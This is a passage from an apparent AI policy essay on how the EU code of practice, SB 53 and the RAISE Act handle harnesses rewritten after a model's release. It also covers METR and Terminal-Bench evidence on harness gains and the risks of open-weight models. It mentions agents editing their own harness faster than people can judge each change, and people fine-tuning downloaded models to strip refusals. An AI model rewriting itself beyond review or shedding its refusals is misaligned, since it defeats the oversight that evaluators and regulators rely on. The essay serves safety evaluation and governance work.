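SB 53 also covers large developers' internal use of their models, where self-built harnesses are likely to appear first. Developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries could reveal a harness change that no public report mentions, but only if the company checks for such changes.

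The table applies these rules to a harness that an AI system rewrites after the model's release.

| Rule | The developer's own product gets the new harness | Another company or user builds it |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | New assessment if the change materially undermines the safety case | The developer must reassess if it has reason to believe the same; the builder has no duties as a model provider |
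| SB 53 | New report only if the developer counts the change as a substantial modification | No new report |
| The company framework described above | More frequent tests are optional | More frequent tests are optional |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so its treatment of harness changes is still untested. None of the rules in the table depends on whether a person or a machine wrote the harness. But an agent that edits itself several times a day can make a large change before anyone has decided whether the previous one was material.

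### Do strong models gain too little to matter?

One reply is that the models that pose the greatest risk gain the least from a new harness, as several of the experiments on builders found. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from the safety evaluator METR, provides direct evidence for this. It compared commercial harnesses with METR's own simple ones by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's harness in 50.7% of statistical resamples, almost an exact tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's harness in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

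This makes it less likely that METR's earlier results missed a large gain from commercial products. It is weaker evidence about a harness built specifically for the tasks. People mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended its runs by offering further help when there was no user. An automatic builder would probably find and remove that kind of mismatch quickly.

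The reply also depends on the tasks. Shah and Kathrotia conclude that on short problems extra structure mostly helps weaker models, but that on long projects it lets strong models solve problems they could not finish alone. The Terminal-Bench 4 results fit this. Claude Opus 5 solved between 30% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the harness, the widest range of any model. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the weakest model, solved between 3% and 10%. Part of Claude's range comes from harnesses that held it back, but an evaluator using one of them would have badly underestimated the model. AISI also found that newer models gain more than older ones from extra computation.

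A strong model often gains little from a better harness because it already passes most of the tests, but the tests that matter for a release decision are the ones it still mostly fails. A gain of a few points also matters more for a model just below the threshold than a gain of 30 points for one far below it.

### Models that anyone can download

A company that offers its model only over the internet can't control every harness that customers build, but it can watch how they use the model, limit access or withdraw it. Once it publishes the weights, it loses those options. Anyone can then run a harness search, fine-tune the model to remove its refusals, and share the result, and the company may never learn that the search took place.

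The EU code still requires the developer to update its assessment if it has reason to believe the safety case no longer holds, and it lists public forums and software repositories among the places to watch. But even after a new assessment, the developer can't recall the copies that people already have. Under SB 53, releasing weights counts as deployment, because the law covers making a model available for "modification, copying, or combination with other software". The report is due at release, and a harness that someone else builds later doesn't trigger another report.

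People can therefore learn of new dangers by repeating the tests on an open-weight model, but they can't undo its release, so the margin has to cover harnesses that people may build while the model is still worth using. Before publishing the weights, a developer could run the strongest harness search it can afford on the dangerous-ability tests, with the model's refusals removed, and add a margin for better harness builders in the future. This would cost more than an ordinary evaluation, but it is the developer's last chance to act on the result.
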